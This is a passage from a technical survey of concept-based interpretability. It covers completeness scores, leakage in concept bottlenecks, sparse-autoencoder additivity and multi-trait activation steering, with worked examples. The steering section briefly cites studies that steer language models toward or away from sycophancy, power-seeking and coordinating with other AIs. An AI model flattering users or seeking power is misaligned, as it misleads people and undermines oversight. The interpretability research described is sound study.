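where the sum runs over all sets S of the other concepts. No other rule satisfies four conditions at once: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable concepts get equal shares, a concept that never helps gets nothing, and adding two completeness scores adds their shares.

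In the odd-number example with two concepts, each gets 0.5 despite being useless alone. Redundancy, by contrast, lowers a concept's share. If two copies of a concept each reach 0.9 alone and 0.9 together, each gets 0.45. A small share may therefore mean that the analyst listed the concept twice. With 53 concepts there are about nine quadrillion subsets, so analysts have to estimate the shares.

In the film reviews, the shares were 0.28 for blunt criticism, 0.31 for milder negativity (words such as "not" and "doesn't"), and 0.17 and 0.14 for the two positive concepts. They add up to 0.90, although exact shares would add up to 0.97. A concept's share and its effect on the output are different quantities, since milder negativity has the largest share even though its phrases only lowered the average score to 0.36. Yeh and colleagues suspect that this concept helps with weakly negative reviews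 that blunt criticism misses.

### High scores from the wrong concepts

A set of concepts can be complete even if the network uses none of them. The four objects from earlier sections are the red cube at (1, 1), the red sphere at (1, −1), the blue cube at (−1, 1) and the blue sphere at (−1, −1). Suppose the output depends only on colour, the first number, and an analyst proposes the vectors (1, 1) for "red cube" and (1, −1) for "red sphere". The dot products of these two vectors with an activation add up to twice the activation's first number, so q can recover the colour perfectly. Completeness is therefore 1, even though the only concept the network uses is "red".

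Random vectors work too if there are enough of them. In a space of d dimensions, the dot products with almost any d vectors determine the whole activation, just as d equations determine d unknowns. Far fewer vectors may be enough to separate a few classes. Images make this easier because each patch has its own scores. On a grid of 7 by 7 patches, q receives 2,597 numbers from 53 concepts.

Yeh and colleagues keep the original h so that the score depends on the model they want to explain. This does little to ensure that dependence when q is powerful, because q can predict the class by itself and then output an activation typical of that class. *CEBaB* (2022), a benchmark of restaurant reviews, uses the same kind of q and reports completeness above 0.9 for all its models with just four concepts (food, service, ambiance and noise). We would need the score of four random vectors to interpret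 this figure.

Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, show how little the measure depends on the inside of the network. They replace the correct labels with the network's own answers, coded as +1 and −1, and consider a single concept c that is either present or absent. The best accuracy is then

A = ½ + ½ Σ P(c = ℓ) · |average answer when c = ℓ|

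where ℓ stands for present and absent in turn. Suppose 40 of 100 pictures contain stripes and the network answers "zebra" on 36 of them, but on only 6 of the other 60. The average answers are 0.8 and −0.8, so A is 0.9. Nobody has to train q, since the best q simply guesses the more common answer in each group. But if dry grass appeared in exactly the same 40 pictures, it would get the same 0.9, whether the network had detected stripes or grass.

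Feng and colleagues derive their own measures from three axioms. A concept's overall impact must be a sum over examples. The impact must stay the same when an example is split into two identical ones with the same total probability. It must also be larger where the concept and the answer agree. Several measures satisfy these axioms. The average answer among pictures with the concept measures whether the concept is sufficient. The average presence of the concept among pictures called "zebra" measures whether it is necessary. In the example, 90 per cent of the striped pictures get the answer "zebra", and 86 per cent of the "zebra" answers go to striped pictures.

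One paper associates completeness with sufficiency and TCAV with necessity. The link to TCAV is weak, though, because the theorem behind it covers a continuous version of TCAV at the last layer. For an error below 0.1, the theorem requires a network that predicts "zebra" only if the activation lies within about 3 degrees of the class's weight vector.

### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of labelled concepts and then computes its output from those predictions alone. Each prediction is a number, which can carry more information than the concept it is named after, so the output can still depend on something other than the concepts. This effect is called leakage. Suppose two species of bird both have yellow wings, and the model gives "yellow wings" a probability of 0.8 for one species and 0.9 for the other. Both predictions are right, but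 the model can use the difference between them to tell the species apart.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage as occurring when the predicted concept ĉ carries more information about the label y than the true concept c does, or I(ĉ; y) > I(c; y). For the two birds, the prediction carries one bit of information about the species and the true concept carries none. Some models also give their output layer a separate path from the input, which lets information bypass the concepts.

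The problem is the same as with a powerful q, except that the model's own output layer does the decoding. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes it using two properties: a representation is sufficient if it keeps all the information about something, and minimal if it contains nothing else. Completeness tests only for sufficiency, so it doesn't detect leakage, which is a failure of minimality.

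Accurate concept predictions can leak, as the birds show, so researchers need to test for leakage separately. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) trains one linear classifier on the true concepts and another on the predicted ones. If the second classifier predicts the label better, the predicted concepts must contain extra information about it. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrains models after shuffling the concept labels among the pictures. The shuffled labels don't describe the pictures, so a model that still classifies well is getting its information some other way. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage, but a model trained without human concept labels leaked strongly.

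Like completeness, these tests depend on a decoder. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found in synthetic experiments that the choice of classifier affected how stable their leakage estimates were.

A model can also have little leakage because it does not predict the label from its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage as how much more information predicted concepts carry about the label than true concepts do, in one training run per design. Leakage was 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model, 0.108 for a probabilistic one and 0.002 for ECBM. ECBM predicts the label from the image, so it does not need the concepts to carry extra information.

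Hard concept bottleneck models round each concept prediction to yes or no before using it, which removes the difference between 0.8 and 0.9. *CBM-Bench* (2026) instead tests the concepts by intervention. It ranks them by how much masking each one changes the correct class's score, then inserts or deletes them in that order. A model does well if inserting a few concepts restores most of its performance and deleting them destroys it. This comes closer to measuring what the model uses, although a leaking concept would also pass.

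### How much of the activation do the concepts cover?

Niedermayer, Monschein and Waldhorst (2026), in *Measuring Concept Completeness for Explainability in AI-Driven Network Functions*, object that a set can count as complete while covering only a small part of the activation. They drop the learned map and compute the share of the activations' variance that lies in the space spanned by the concept vectors:

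coverage = variance of the projected activations / total variance

They applied this to three systems for computer networks. One chooses the quality of a video stream, one controls how fast to send data and one detects denial-of-service attacks. The 16, 8 and 10 concepts for these systems covered only 13, 9 and 13 per cent of the variance, respectively. This was still about 26 to 39 times as much as the same number of random vectors would be expected to cover, which is 0.5 per cent or less because the activations have 3,096 dimensions.

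Niedermayer and colleagues attribute the low scores to the large number of dimensions. To address this, they keep only as many of the strongest principal components as the concepts can cover almost completely. These components hold 76 per cent of the variance for the system that controls sending speed, a share they call substantial, and between 58 and 64 per cent for the others.

These higher figures are not very informative about the concepts, because once only eight components remain, almost any eight vectors, even random ones, span the whole remaining space. The 76 per cent is therefore roughly the share of the variance in the eight strongest components, whatever the concepts mean. The original coverage score is more informative, provided one compares it with the score for random vectors.

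Coverage also measures something different from completeness, and Niedermayer and colleagues acknowledge that coverage may omit features that vary little but determine the output.

### Concepts with several dimensions

Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD), which Johanna Vielhaben and colleagues introduced in 2023, connects coverage to the output. Each concept is a subspace instead of a single direction. MCD groups activations that lie close to a common low-dimensional subspace, then uses PCA within each group to find the subspace's main directions. A residual subspace captures whatever the concepts don't cover, so every activation is exactly the sum of its concept parts and a residual.

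If only a linear step follows the activation, the output splits into concept and residual parts just as the activation does. Suppose the activation is (3, 1, 2), the class's weights are (2, 1, 0.5), and the concept "wheel" occupies the first two dimensions. The wheel contributes 2·3 + 1·1 = 7, and the residual, in the third dimension, contributes 0.5·2 = 1. They add up to 8, which is the logit, the class's score before conversion to a probability.

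This sum is exact even for useless concepts, because the residual contains everything they miss. The useful information is the size of the residual's contribution. For a whole class, MCD projects the class's weight vector onto the concept subspaces, so its completeness score needs no learned map. The analyst can still raise the score by giving each concept more dimensions, which makes the concepts harder to describe.

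MCD's concepts can be hard for people to understand. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025) kept MCD's decomposition but changed how it finds concepts. Their version, HU-MCD, uses an image segmentation model to cut out whole objects and parts, and a masking scheme that lets the network process a segment without a filled-in background.

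In one study, 41 people tried to match a highlighted region to one of five concepts. They chose correctly 70 per cent of the time for HU-MCD, 43 per cent for ACE and 31 per cent for MCD. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. People could recognise MCD's concepts for a class but often could not tell them apart because they were too similar, so an exact decomposition of the output can still be hard to interpret.

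Grobrügge and colleagues also masked each concept's regions, starting with the most relevant concept. The classifier's accuracy dropped faster with HU-MCD's ranking than with MCD's or ACE's. But HU-MCD's contributions, like MCD's, are exact only for layers followed only by linear operations.

### Separating the sources of error

Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, analyse this limit for concept extraction in general. An encoder turns the activation a into concept strengths, and a decoder turns the strengths into a reconstruction â. The explanation starts from a baseline, the output when all strengths are zero, and gives each concept a contribution to the output. This process can go wrong in several ways, each with its own error.

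| Error | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction | the activation a and its reconstruction â |
| Fidelity | the original output h(a) and the output h(â) |
| Additivity | h(â) and the baseline plus all contributions |
| Attribution | h(a) and the baseline plus all contributions |
| Model completeness | h(a) and the best prediction that any function of the strengths can make |

Each error is a root mean square over inputs. Suppose that, for one input, the original output is 10, the reconstruction gives 9, and the baseline and contributions add up to 7. The fidelity error is 1, the additivity error is 2 and the attribution error is 3. The attribution error is at most the sum of the other two, but it can be smaller. If the baseline and contributions added up to 10, they would match the original output by accident, and the attribution error would be 0 even though the other two errors would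 each be 1.

Kůr and colleagues compare outputs with the network's own outputs, not with the correct labels as Yeh and colleagues do. Their completeness error allows any function of the strengths, so it is even more lenient than a learned q. Their fidelity error is stricter because it uses the given decoder and the original h.

Their main guarantee starts from the reconstruction error. Suppose h is Lipschitz with constant L, which means that moving the activation by some distance changes the output by at most L times that distance. Then

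completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L · reconstruction error

The right-hand inequality follows from applying the Lipschitz condition to a and â for every input and averaging. The left-hand inequality holds because the completeness error is the lowest error that any allowed function achieves, and decoding the strengths and then applying h is one of those functions. In the first section's example, h multiplied the second number by 100, so L is 100. Replacing (10, 0.1) with (10, 0) gives a reconstruction error of 0.1, so the bound is 10, which is exactly how much the output changed.

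For the contributions, Kůr and colleagues consider three rules. Insertion adds one concept to the baseline and measures the change in the output. Occlusion removes one concept from the full set. The third rule multiplies the concept's strength by the derivative of the output with respect to that strength. They prove that all three agree, with an additivity error of zero, if the step from strengths to output is affine:

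output = b + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …

When the output is linear in the concept scores sᵢ, with weights wᵢ, inserting or removing concept i changes the output by wᵢsᵢ, and the derivative is wᵢ. This applies to PCA, matrix factorisation and SAEs when they are used to explain a logit at the last layer. It holds even if the encoder is nonlinear, but it doesn't extend to probabilities. At earlier layers, the insertion, occlusion and derivative rules can disagree. For example, ReLU(p + q − 1) outputs 1 when p = q = 1, but insertion gives p and q contributions of 0 each, and occlusion gives them 1 each.

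They tested the bounds on ResNet-50, an image classifier, with 5, 25 or 50 concepts from five extraction methods. The fidelity error was about a quarter of its bound just before the final layer and a tenth at the end of the last block of layers. The bound assumes that every error lies in the direction that affects the output most, but the real errors spread over many directions. Training new functions on the strengths reduced the error by at most about 9 per cent, so those functions could extract little more than the decoders already had.

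With the affine decoders, the contributions added up to the reconstructed logit with an additivity error below 0.00002. But the fidelity error for the class the network chose was about 6. An error of 6 in one logit, with the others unchanged, shifts the odds between that class and any other by a factor of about 400. A user who checked only additivity would have missed this error.

Kůr and colleagues point out that the guarantee does not ensure that the concepts are meaningful. An explanation that lists every neuron as a concept has a reconstruction error of zero and therefore perfect fidelity and completeness.

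### Building the concepts into the model

One way to eliminate the fidelity error is to make the reconstruction part of the model. *FaCT*, by Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), inserts an SAE into an image classifier and computes the output from the reconstruction. The later layers never receive the original activation, so all the information they use passes through the concepts.

To split the output among the concepts, FaCT uses B-cos layers in place of ordinary ones. A neuron in such a layer, with a weight vector w of length 1, computes

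(w·x) · |cos(x, w)|ᴮ⁻¹

If B is 2, w is (1, 0) and the input is (3, 4), the dot product is 3 and the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 1.8. Multiplying the input by the weights (0.6, 0) gives the same result. The layers have no added constants, so for any given input the chain of layers acts like a single matrix. Multiplying that matrix's entries by the concept strengths gives contributions that add up exactly to each logit, even for concepts in early layers.

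Parchami-Araghi and colleagues started from trained B-cos networks and added SAEs with 8,192 or 16,384 concepts. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, accuracy fell by less than 3 per cent compared with the same networks without SAEs. On photographs of birds, it fell by less than 1 per cent for SAEs at the middle and late layers. Processing 50,000 pictures took 108 to 112 seconds instead of 104. The larger limitation is that FaCT explains only models built this way, so it can't account exactly for the output of an existing classifier with ordinary layers.

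The concepts are shared between classes, which helps explain mistakes. When the model labelled a basketball picture "volleyball", concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs contributed to the logits for both classes. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also deleted concepts in order of their contributions, and the logit fell faster than when they ordered the concepts by either of two common estimates of importance. In early layers, much of the initial drop came from a few concepts that were active in every picture, possibly because they represent the average activation. The contributions still gave the better ranking when these concepts were left in place. The researchers caution that faithful contributions don't make the concepts interpretable, and people gave some of the concepts low ratings.

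A concept's exact contribution can differ from the change in output when the concept is removed, because the effective weights depend on the whole input. In the example above, the second number contributes 0 to the output of 1.8, but removing it changes the input to (3, 0), which raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3.

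## Do the effects of single concepts add up to their joint effect?

By design, an SAE's reconstruction adds up its features' contributions, but an analyst usually wants to know the features' effects on the output. These effects would be guaranteed to add up if the rest of the network were affine, but real networks contain many nonlinear steps. If removing "dirt" lowers the score for "shovel" by 2 and removing "ski pants" lowers it by 1, removing both may not lower it by 3.

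### Why effects interact

In the earlier example, ReLU(p + q − 1), two concepts reinforce each other because the output rises only when both are present. By contrast, the output of 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q) is 1 whether one or both concepts are present. If an input contains both, removing either one alone doesn't change the output, so an analyst who removes concepts one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

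Transformers have other sources of interaction. They rescale activation vectors between steps, so a feature that makes a vector longer weakens the effect of the others. Their attention heads also multiply numbers computed from different activation vectors.

An SAE feature always adds the same direction to the reconstruction, but its effect on the output can depend on the context. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same feature from the language model Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. Few features changed the scores in a consistent direction. The effects varied most across contexts for features that were active whenever the model had to copy a word or apply a rule from the prompt. This makes sense, since removing a feature that helps with copying should mainly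 affect the word the model was about to copy, and that word differs from prompt to prompt.

### The additivity residual

Ma and colleagues therefore measure additivity separately for each prompt. They take the 16 strongest SAE features at one layer and one token position, keep some of them and remove the rest. If S is the set they keep, the new activation is

a(S) = a₀ + the sum of cᵢfᵢ over all features i in S

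where cᵢ is a feature's strength and fᵢ is its vector. The vector a₀ contains everything else, including the SAE's reconstruction error, and never changes. Keeping all 16 features gives back the original activation. The rest of the network then runs as usual, and the researchers record one number, such as the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the wrong one.

If effects add, the output for a subset S of features is a constant plus one fixed amount for each feature in the subset. Ma and colleagues find the constant and amounts that fit best over all subsets. The additivity residual is the share of the output's variance that this fit leaves unexplained.

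Suppose there are only two features, and the output is 0 with neither, 2 with the first, 1 with the second and 5 with both.

| Features kept | Output | Best sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| first | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| second | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| both | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The outputs have a mean of 2 and a variance of 3.5. The first feature adds 2 without the second and 4 with it, so its effect in the best additive fit is the average, 3. The second feature's effect is likewise 2. The mean squared difference between the fit and the outputs is 0.25, so the residual is 0.25/3.5, or about 7 per cent. For the two ReLU rules above, the residual is a third.

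The 0.25 also follows from the interaction, which is 5 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 2, by dividing it by 4 and squaring the result. Ma and colleagues prove that the unexplained variance is always a sum of such squares, one for every group of two or more features. Each square uses the group's interaction averaged over all ways of keeping or removing the other features.

The residual of 7 per cent is what remains with the best possible set of effects. Simpler measurements are common in practice, and they can fail badly even when the residual is low. Adding each feature alone to the empty state gives effects of 2 and 1, which predict an output of 3 for both, but the real output is 5. Removing each feature alone from the full state gives drops of 4 and 3, which predict a joint drop of 7, but the real drop is 5. Shapley values don't reveal the problem either, because their shares (here 3 and 2) always add up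 to the total.

Sixteen features have 65,536 subsets, so Ma and colleagues sample 384 per prompt. They fit the effects on 256 of these and compute the residual on the other 128. This procedure recovered the known residuals of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 in artificial outputs.

### Mostly small residuals

The main experiments used three language models (Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B) and six behaviours, including copying a name, making a verb agree with its subject and recalling a fact. Tests on other layers and four smaller models brought the total to 57 settings, and the median residual was positive in all of them.

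That result alone is not very informative, because a ratio of squared errors can't be negative and nobody expects a nonlinear network to be exactly additive. The size of the residuals matters more. Across the 18 main combinations of model and behaviour, the median residual ranged from 1.5 to 8.2 per cent, so single effects explained more than 90 per cent of the variance in a typical prompt.

All 18 come from layers roughly two thirds to three quarters of the way through the network, and earlier layers were less additive. For fact recall in Mistral, the residual was 27 per cent at layer 8 and 6 per cent at layer 24. It fell from the earliest to the latest layer in eight of nine such comparisons, all but name copying in Llama. This is probably because a later activation goes through fewer nonlinear steps before the output. Random directions showed the same trend, so better SAEs in later layers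 aren't the only cause.

The design also makes the problem easier in some ways, because it keeps everything outside the 16 features fixed and changes only one layer and one token position at a time. An explanation that involves features at several layers or positions may have many more interactions. The number of features also matters, since the residual for comparing numbers in Gemma-3 1B rose from 4.6 per cent with six features to 8.7 per cent with 20.

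In another respect the test is harsh, because it removes half of the strongest features on average, which can produce activations that never occur in normal use. When Ma and colleagues removed only half of each contribution, the residual fell in eight of nine settings. This is expected, since smooth functions are nearly linear over short distances. Single effects are therefore a better guide to small changes than to the complete removal of several concepts.

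### Comparison with random rotations

Low residuals could mean that SAE features are well chosen, or that the rest of the network is so close to affine that almost any directions would do. To separate these possibilities, Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 contributions with 16 random mixtures of them that span the same subspace and have the same sum. With three contributions x, y and z, one such set of mixtures is

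(−x + 2y + 2z)/3, (2x − y + 2z)/3 and (2x + 2y − z)/3

These add up to x + y + z, so keeping all of them again gives the original activation.

The median residual was lower for the SAE features than for the mixtures in all 18 comparisons. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral, it was 0.022 for the SAE features and 0.120 for the mixtures. Some of the differences were very small. For comparing numbers in Mistral, the medians were 0.0646 and 0.0656, and the SAE features had a lower residual than the typical mixture on only 54 of 100 prompts.

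This is good evidence that the choice of directions matters, but the comparison may favour the SAE. Keeping only the first mixture above leaves feature x with a strength of minus a third, but SAE features never have negative strengths. The mixtures may therefore produce more unusual activations, which could increase the residual regardless of what the features mean. It would be useful to repeat the comparison with concepts from another method, such as non-negative matrix factorisation, instead of random mixtures.

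### Adding pairs

If single effects aren't enough, the next step is to add an effect for each pair of features that applies only when both are present. In the example with outputs 0, 2, 1 and 5, single effects of 2 and 1 and a pair effect of 2 reproduce all four outputs. With 16 features there are 120 pairs, so the model grows from 17 fitted numbers to 137.

Ma and colleagues compared the two models by how well they ranked unseen subsets by their output. Adding pairs raised the average rank correlation, which they call rank fidelity, from 0.978 to 0.996, and improved it in all 18 combinations. It also reduced a more serious mistake, being wrong about whether a removal would raise or lower the output, from about 9 per cent of subsets to 5 per cent. A control with 120 random triples in place of the pairs did worse, so the improvement did not come simply from having more numbers to fit.

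The share of the residual that pairs of concepts account for depends on the behaviour. It was 87 per cent for subject-verb agreement in Mistral, but only 28 per cent for comparing numbers in Gemma-3 4B, where larger groups must have caused most of the interaction.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether reconstruction error predicts failures of additivity. Across six SAEs for the same layer of Gemma-3 1B, its correlation with wrong predictions about the direction of change was between −0.11 and −0.01, while the additivity residual's was between 0.27 and 0.43. This doesn't show that reconstruction error is harmless, because the experiment leaves the error in the activation, so whatever the SAE misses can't disturb the output. The comparison also favors the residual, which is computed from the same fitted effects and unseen subsets as the wrong predictions. Still, the result means that one can't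 expect an SAE to have additive effects just because its reconstruction error is low.

### Sixteen steering directions

The effects were much less additive when Ma and colleagues added concepts instead of removing them. They took 16 published steering directions for Llama-3.1 8B, each for a different layer. They tested 1,024 combinations on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering 14 subjects, and measured the share of questions the model answered correctly.

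Single effects left 64 per cent of the variance unexplained. Including pairwise effects reduced this to 39 per cent and raised the rank correlation from 0.59 to 0.78. Someone who tested the 16 directions one by one and combined the best ones would therefore have predicted the result rather poorly.

Adding terms for pairs of concepts lowered the residual in chemistry from 0.92 to 0.57, but raised it in law, from 0.77 to 0.93, and in four other subjects. Adding terms to a model can't raise the true residual, so these increases come from estimating 137 numbers from limited data.

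The 64 per cent isn't directly comparable with the small residuals above. A direction added at layer 12 changes the activations to which later directions are added, so the directions have more opportunities to interact. Answers are also counted as either right or wrong, which makes the output nonlinear even if the underlying scores are linear. If two directions each bring the correct answer halfway to first place, accuracy improves only when both are added.

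### Products in the decoder

Ma and colleagues look for interactions in the output. PolySAE, which the section on composition introduced with the example of "Starbucks", places them in the reconstruction of the activation. In full, its decoder computes the following from the strengths z:

p = Uᵀz

â = b + C₁p + λ₂C₂p² + λ₃C₃p³

The matrix U compresses thousands of feature strengths into a much shorter list p, and p² and p³ contain the squares and cubes of its entries. The last two terms use only the first few dozen entries of p. Squaring produces products of features. For example, if one entry of p is 0.5z₁ + 0.2z₂, its square is 0.25z₁² + 0.2z₁z₂ + 0.04z₂², and 0.2z₁z₂ is large only if both features are strong. If λ₂ and λ₃ are zero, the decoder is linear again.

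Koromilas and colleagues tested how well the single best feature could classify texts, for instance by language or topic. Averaged over four language models and three types of SAE, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose by about 8 percentage points. The increase was about 12 points for GPT-2 Small, the smallest model, and 3 for Gemma-2-2B, the largest, so it's unclear how much of the gain would remain in today's much larger models.

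The products did not improve the reconstruction. The error was slightly higher than for the ordinary SAE in seven of twelve comparisons and lower in only three. We would expect a lower error if activations contained products that a linear decoder can't express. However, the ordinary SAE may be able to compensate by giving frequent combinations their own entries. In that case, the two decoders describe the same activations in different ways, and we can't tell from the reconstruction error which description is closer to how the network itself represents them.

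The correlation of 0.06 mentioned earlier shows that the interactions don't just record how often features occur together, but random interactions would also have a correlation near zero.

PolySAE also doesn't make the effects of single concepts additive, and may make them less so. With an ordinary SAE, removing both "star" and "coffee" changes the reconstruction by the sum of the changes from removing each alone. With PolySAE, removing either one also deletes the vector for their product, but removing both deletes it only once, so the effects don't add up even before the activation reaches the next layer.

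### Can people still read an explanation with interactions?

Ayonrinde and colleagues asked for independent additivity because nobody could learn the meanings of millions of pairs. PolySAE's 16,384 features form 134 million pairs, but most of their interactions are negligible. Among the 10,000 most active features, Koromilas and colleagues found 292,361 pairs with a noticeable interaction. They had GPT-4o-mini rate 70,000 of these for how well the interaction matched the combined meaning of the two features. Of the rated pairs, 8,550 (12 per cent) scored above 0.9 out of 1.

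If the same share, 12 per cent, held for the rest, about 36,000 pairs would be readable, more than twice the number of features. The other 88 per cent would contribute to the reconstruction but have less clear meanings. To interpret the 12 per cent, we would also need ratings for randomly matched pairs, because a language model can often find a connection between two unrelated words.

"Surgery" and a feature for transgender topics combine in a text about gender reassignment surgery, which a reader could have guessed from the two labels. But "star" and "coffee" combine to give "Starbucks", which a reader has to learn separately, like another dictionary entry.

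For a single prompt, Ma and colleagues' additive model needs 16 effects, and adding pairs makes the explanation about eight times as long. In the later layers, where the rank correlation is already 0.978 without pairs, a person who wants to understand the prediction is probably better off with just the single effects and the residual. For the steering directions, single effects leave most of the variance unexplained, so showing them alone would be misleading. An explanation could add only the largest pair effects, but this works only if a few pairs account for most of the pairs' total share. Ma and colleagues report that total but not how it is distributed.

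### Steering with several concepts at once

Steering can test additivity in practice. Koromilas and colleagues added the vectors of two features to GPT-2's activations to produce a combined concept, such as "Canada" plus "oil" for the Keystone pipeline. With PolySAE's vectors, the intended word moved up the model's ranking of next words in 230 of 324 cases and down in 3. On average, PolySAE did better than an ordinary SAE for 21 of 27 concepts. The steering used only the sum of the two single vectors, without the vector for their product. The results therefore show that PolySAE's single vectors add up rather well, though Koromilas and colleagues present them as evidence for the learned interactions.

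Most work on steering uses the difference between the average activations of texts with and without a trait. To steer two traits, one can simply add both vectors:

a + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂

Adding α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ to an activation moves it along v₁ by α₁ + α₂cos θ, if both vectors have length 1 and θ is the angle between them. In *ORBIT* (2026), Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues found a cosine of −0.45 between the vectors for a concise and an expert tone, and 0.46 between those for a casual and an empathetic tone. Adding one unit of each vector in a pair therefore moves the activation by 0.55 along each vector in the first pair and by 1.46 along each in the second. If the vectors are not rescaled, the longest can also dominate the sum.

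Such overlap is different from a failure of additivity, although papers on steering often call both "interference". In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tried to make Llama 2 7B Chat less sycophantic and warmer at the same time. The table shows the percentage of times the model preferred the sycophantic or warm answer. The fourth row adds the two single effects to the unsteered values.

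| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| none | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| more warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| both, predicted | 45.5 | 31.0 |
| both, measured | 51.5 | 30.0 |

The combination failed to make the model warm because the sycophancy vector also reduced warmth, but the individual effects on warmth added up almost perfectly. Ogasawara and colleagues changed the coordinates so that adjusting one trait did not shift the other's coordinate, and warmth rose to 42.0. They suspect that the remaining loss of warmth partly reflects a real connection between the traits.

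They also measured how much the score for one trait varied as they changed the strength of another. For traits with strongly overlapping vectors, such as seeking power and coordinating with other AIs (cosine 0.87), using separate coordinates and setting each trait to a fixed level reduced this variation from 1.51 to 0.83 on average, leaving more than half of it. Even wealth-seeking and short-sightedness, with a cosine of only 0.03, influenced each other somewhat. Perpendicular vectors therefore don't guarantee independent effects, as one would expect if later layers mix them.

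Earlier results on simply adding concept vectors conflict. Teun van der Weij and colleagues found it largely unsuccessful in 2024, but *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) reports success with weighted sums added at every layer. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, suggest that the choice of layers and the angles between vectors explain much of the disagreement. In four models, they added each vector at the layer where it worked best alone. The output-language vectors combined well with a behaviour vector that was almost orthogonal to them. They combined less reliably with the conciseness vector, which overlaps slightly with them in late layers. Asking for a short answer in the target language usually worked better than adding those vectors. These results fit their explanation but cover very few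 combinations of traits.

A larger study shows that nearly orthogonal vectors can still interact strongly. In *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026) combined nine languages with 14 behavioural directions in nine models. They compared fixed strengths with gates, small linear functions that set each vector's strength from the current activation. The score is a harmonic mean, so failing at either goal lowers it sharply.

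| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Fixed strengths | 49.6 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| Instructions in the prompt | 72.4 |
| Gates trained together | 82.5 |

Both kinds of gates used the same vectors, so the improvement from 64.8 to 82.5 came from adjusting the vectors' strengths to each other. In Llama-3.1 8B, gates trained together were more active at the same time and had the same sign in only 39 per cent of cases, down from 71 per cent. At many points they therefore added more of one vector and less of the other, which fixed strengths can't do.

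The side effects did not add up either. On general-knowledge and reasoning tests, two Llama models averaged 70.7 per cent without steering and 62.3 per cent with one vector at a fixed strength. If the losses added up, the average with two vectors would be about 54 per cent, but it was 41.6 per cent. With gates trained together, it was 63.9 per cent.

Other methods change the geometry more. *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* (2025) trains vectors with a penalty for overlap and uses gates that leave most of them inactive. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) represents concepts as subspaces and combines them with logical operations instead of addition. Ghasemi and colleagues rotate the activation once within a subspace shared by all the traits, which worked better than addition in their own tests. But in Gurgurov and colleagues' comparison, this rotation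 scored 48.2, slightly below plain addition with fixed strengths.

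## Does the network behave the same when its activations are rebuilt from concepts?

When Ma and colleagues removed features, they left the SAE's reconstruction error in the activation, but the substitution test removes it. The analyst runs the network up to some layer, replaces the activation a with its reconstruction â, runs the remaining layers as usual and compares the new output with the original. Unlike Yeh and colleagues' completeness score, the test involves no newly trained network that could make up for what the concepts leave out. Shi and colleagues treat substitution as a level of evidence about features distinct from recovering them and from explaining what they cause.

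### Three ways to compare outputs

A language model's output is a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The most common comparison uses the loss, −log₂ p, where p is the probability of the token that actually comes next. Each extra bit of loss halves that probability. One can also count how often the most probable token stays the same, or compute the KL divergence between the original probabilities p and the new ones q,

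KL = Σ p log₂(p/q)

which is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical.

These measures can disagree. Suppose the reconstruction changes the probabilities of three tokens from 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. If the third token comes next, the loss stays at 3.3 bits and the KL divergence is only 0.03 bits, but the top prediction has changed. If the probabilities of two tokens instead change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, the top prediction stays the same, but the KL divergence is 0.33 bits. The loss is the weakest of the three measures of faithfulness because it compares each set of probabilities with the text, not with the other set.

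### Loss recovered

Researchers often convert the loss to a percentage:

loss recovered = (L₀ − L₁) / (L₀ − L)

L is the original loss, L₁ is the loss with the reconstruction, and L₀ is the loss with something useless in place of the activation, typically all zeros. If these are 5, 6 and 15 bits, the SAE recovers 90 per cent of the loss. But the model with loss L₀ is practically broken, and a model would be too poor to use at most losses between 5 and 15 bits. The missing 10 per cent is a full bit, so the right token is typically only half as probable as before.

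In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) measured the same effect in a real model. They inserted published SAEs with 131,072 features into Llama-3-8B, one layer at a time, and ran the model on short pieces of English web text. The unmodified model's loss was 5.29 bits. In the table, L₀ is the loss of a uniform guess over the whole vocabulary, 16.97 bits.

| Layer | Loss (bits) | Loss recovered | KL (bits) | Same top prediction |
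|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.7 | 11% | 12.1 | 1% |
| 8 | 15.2 | 16% | 11.1 | 0% |
| 12 | 12.1 | 41% | 7.7 | 15% |
| 16 | 10.7 | 53% | 5.9 | 18% |
| 20 | 8.7 | 71% | 3.9 | 36% |
| 24 | 7.9 | 78% | 3.0 | 47% |
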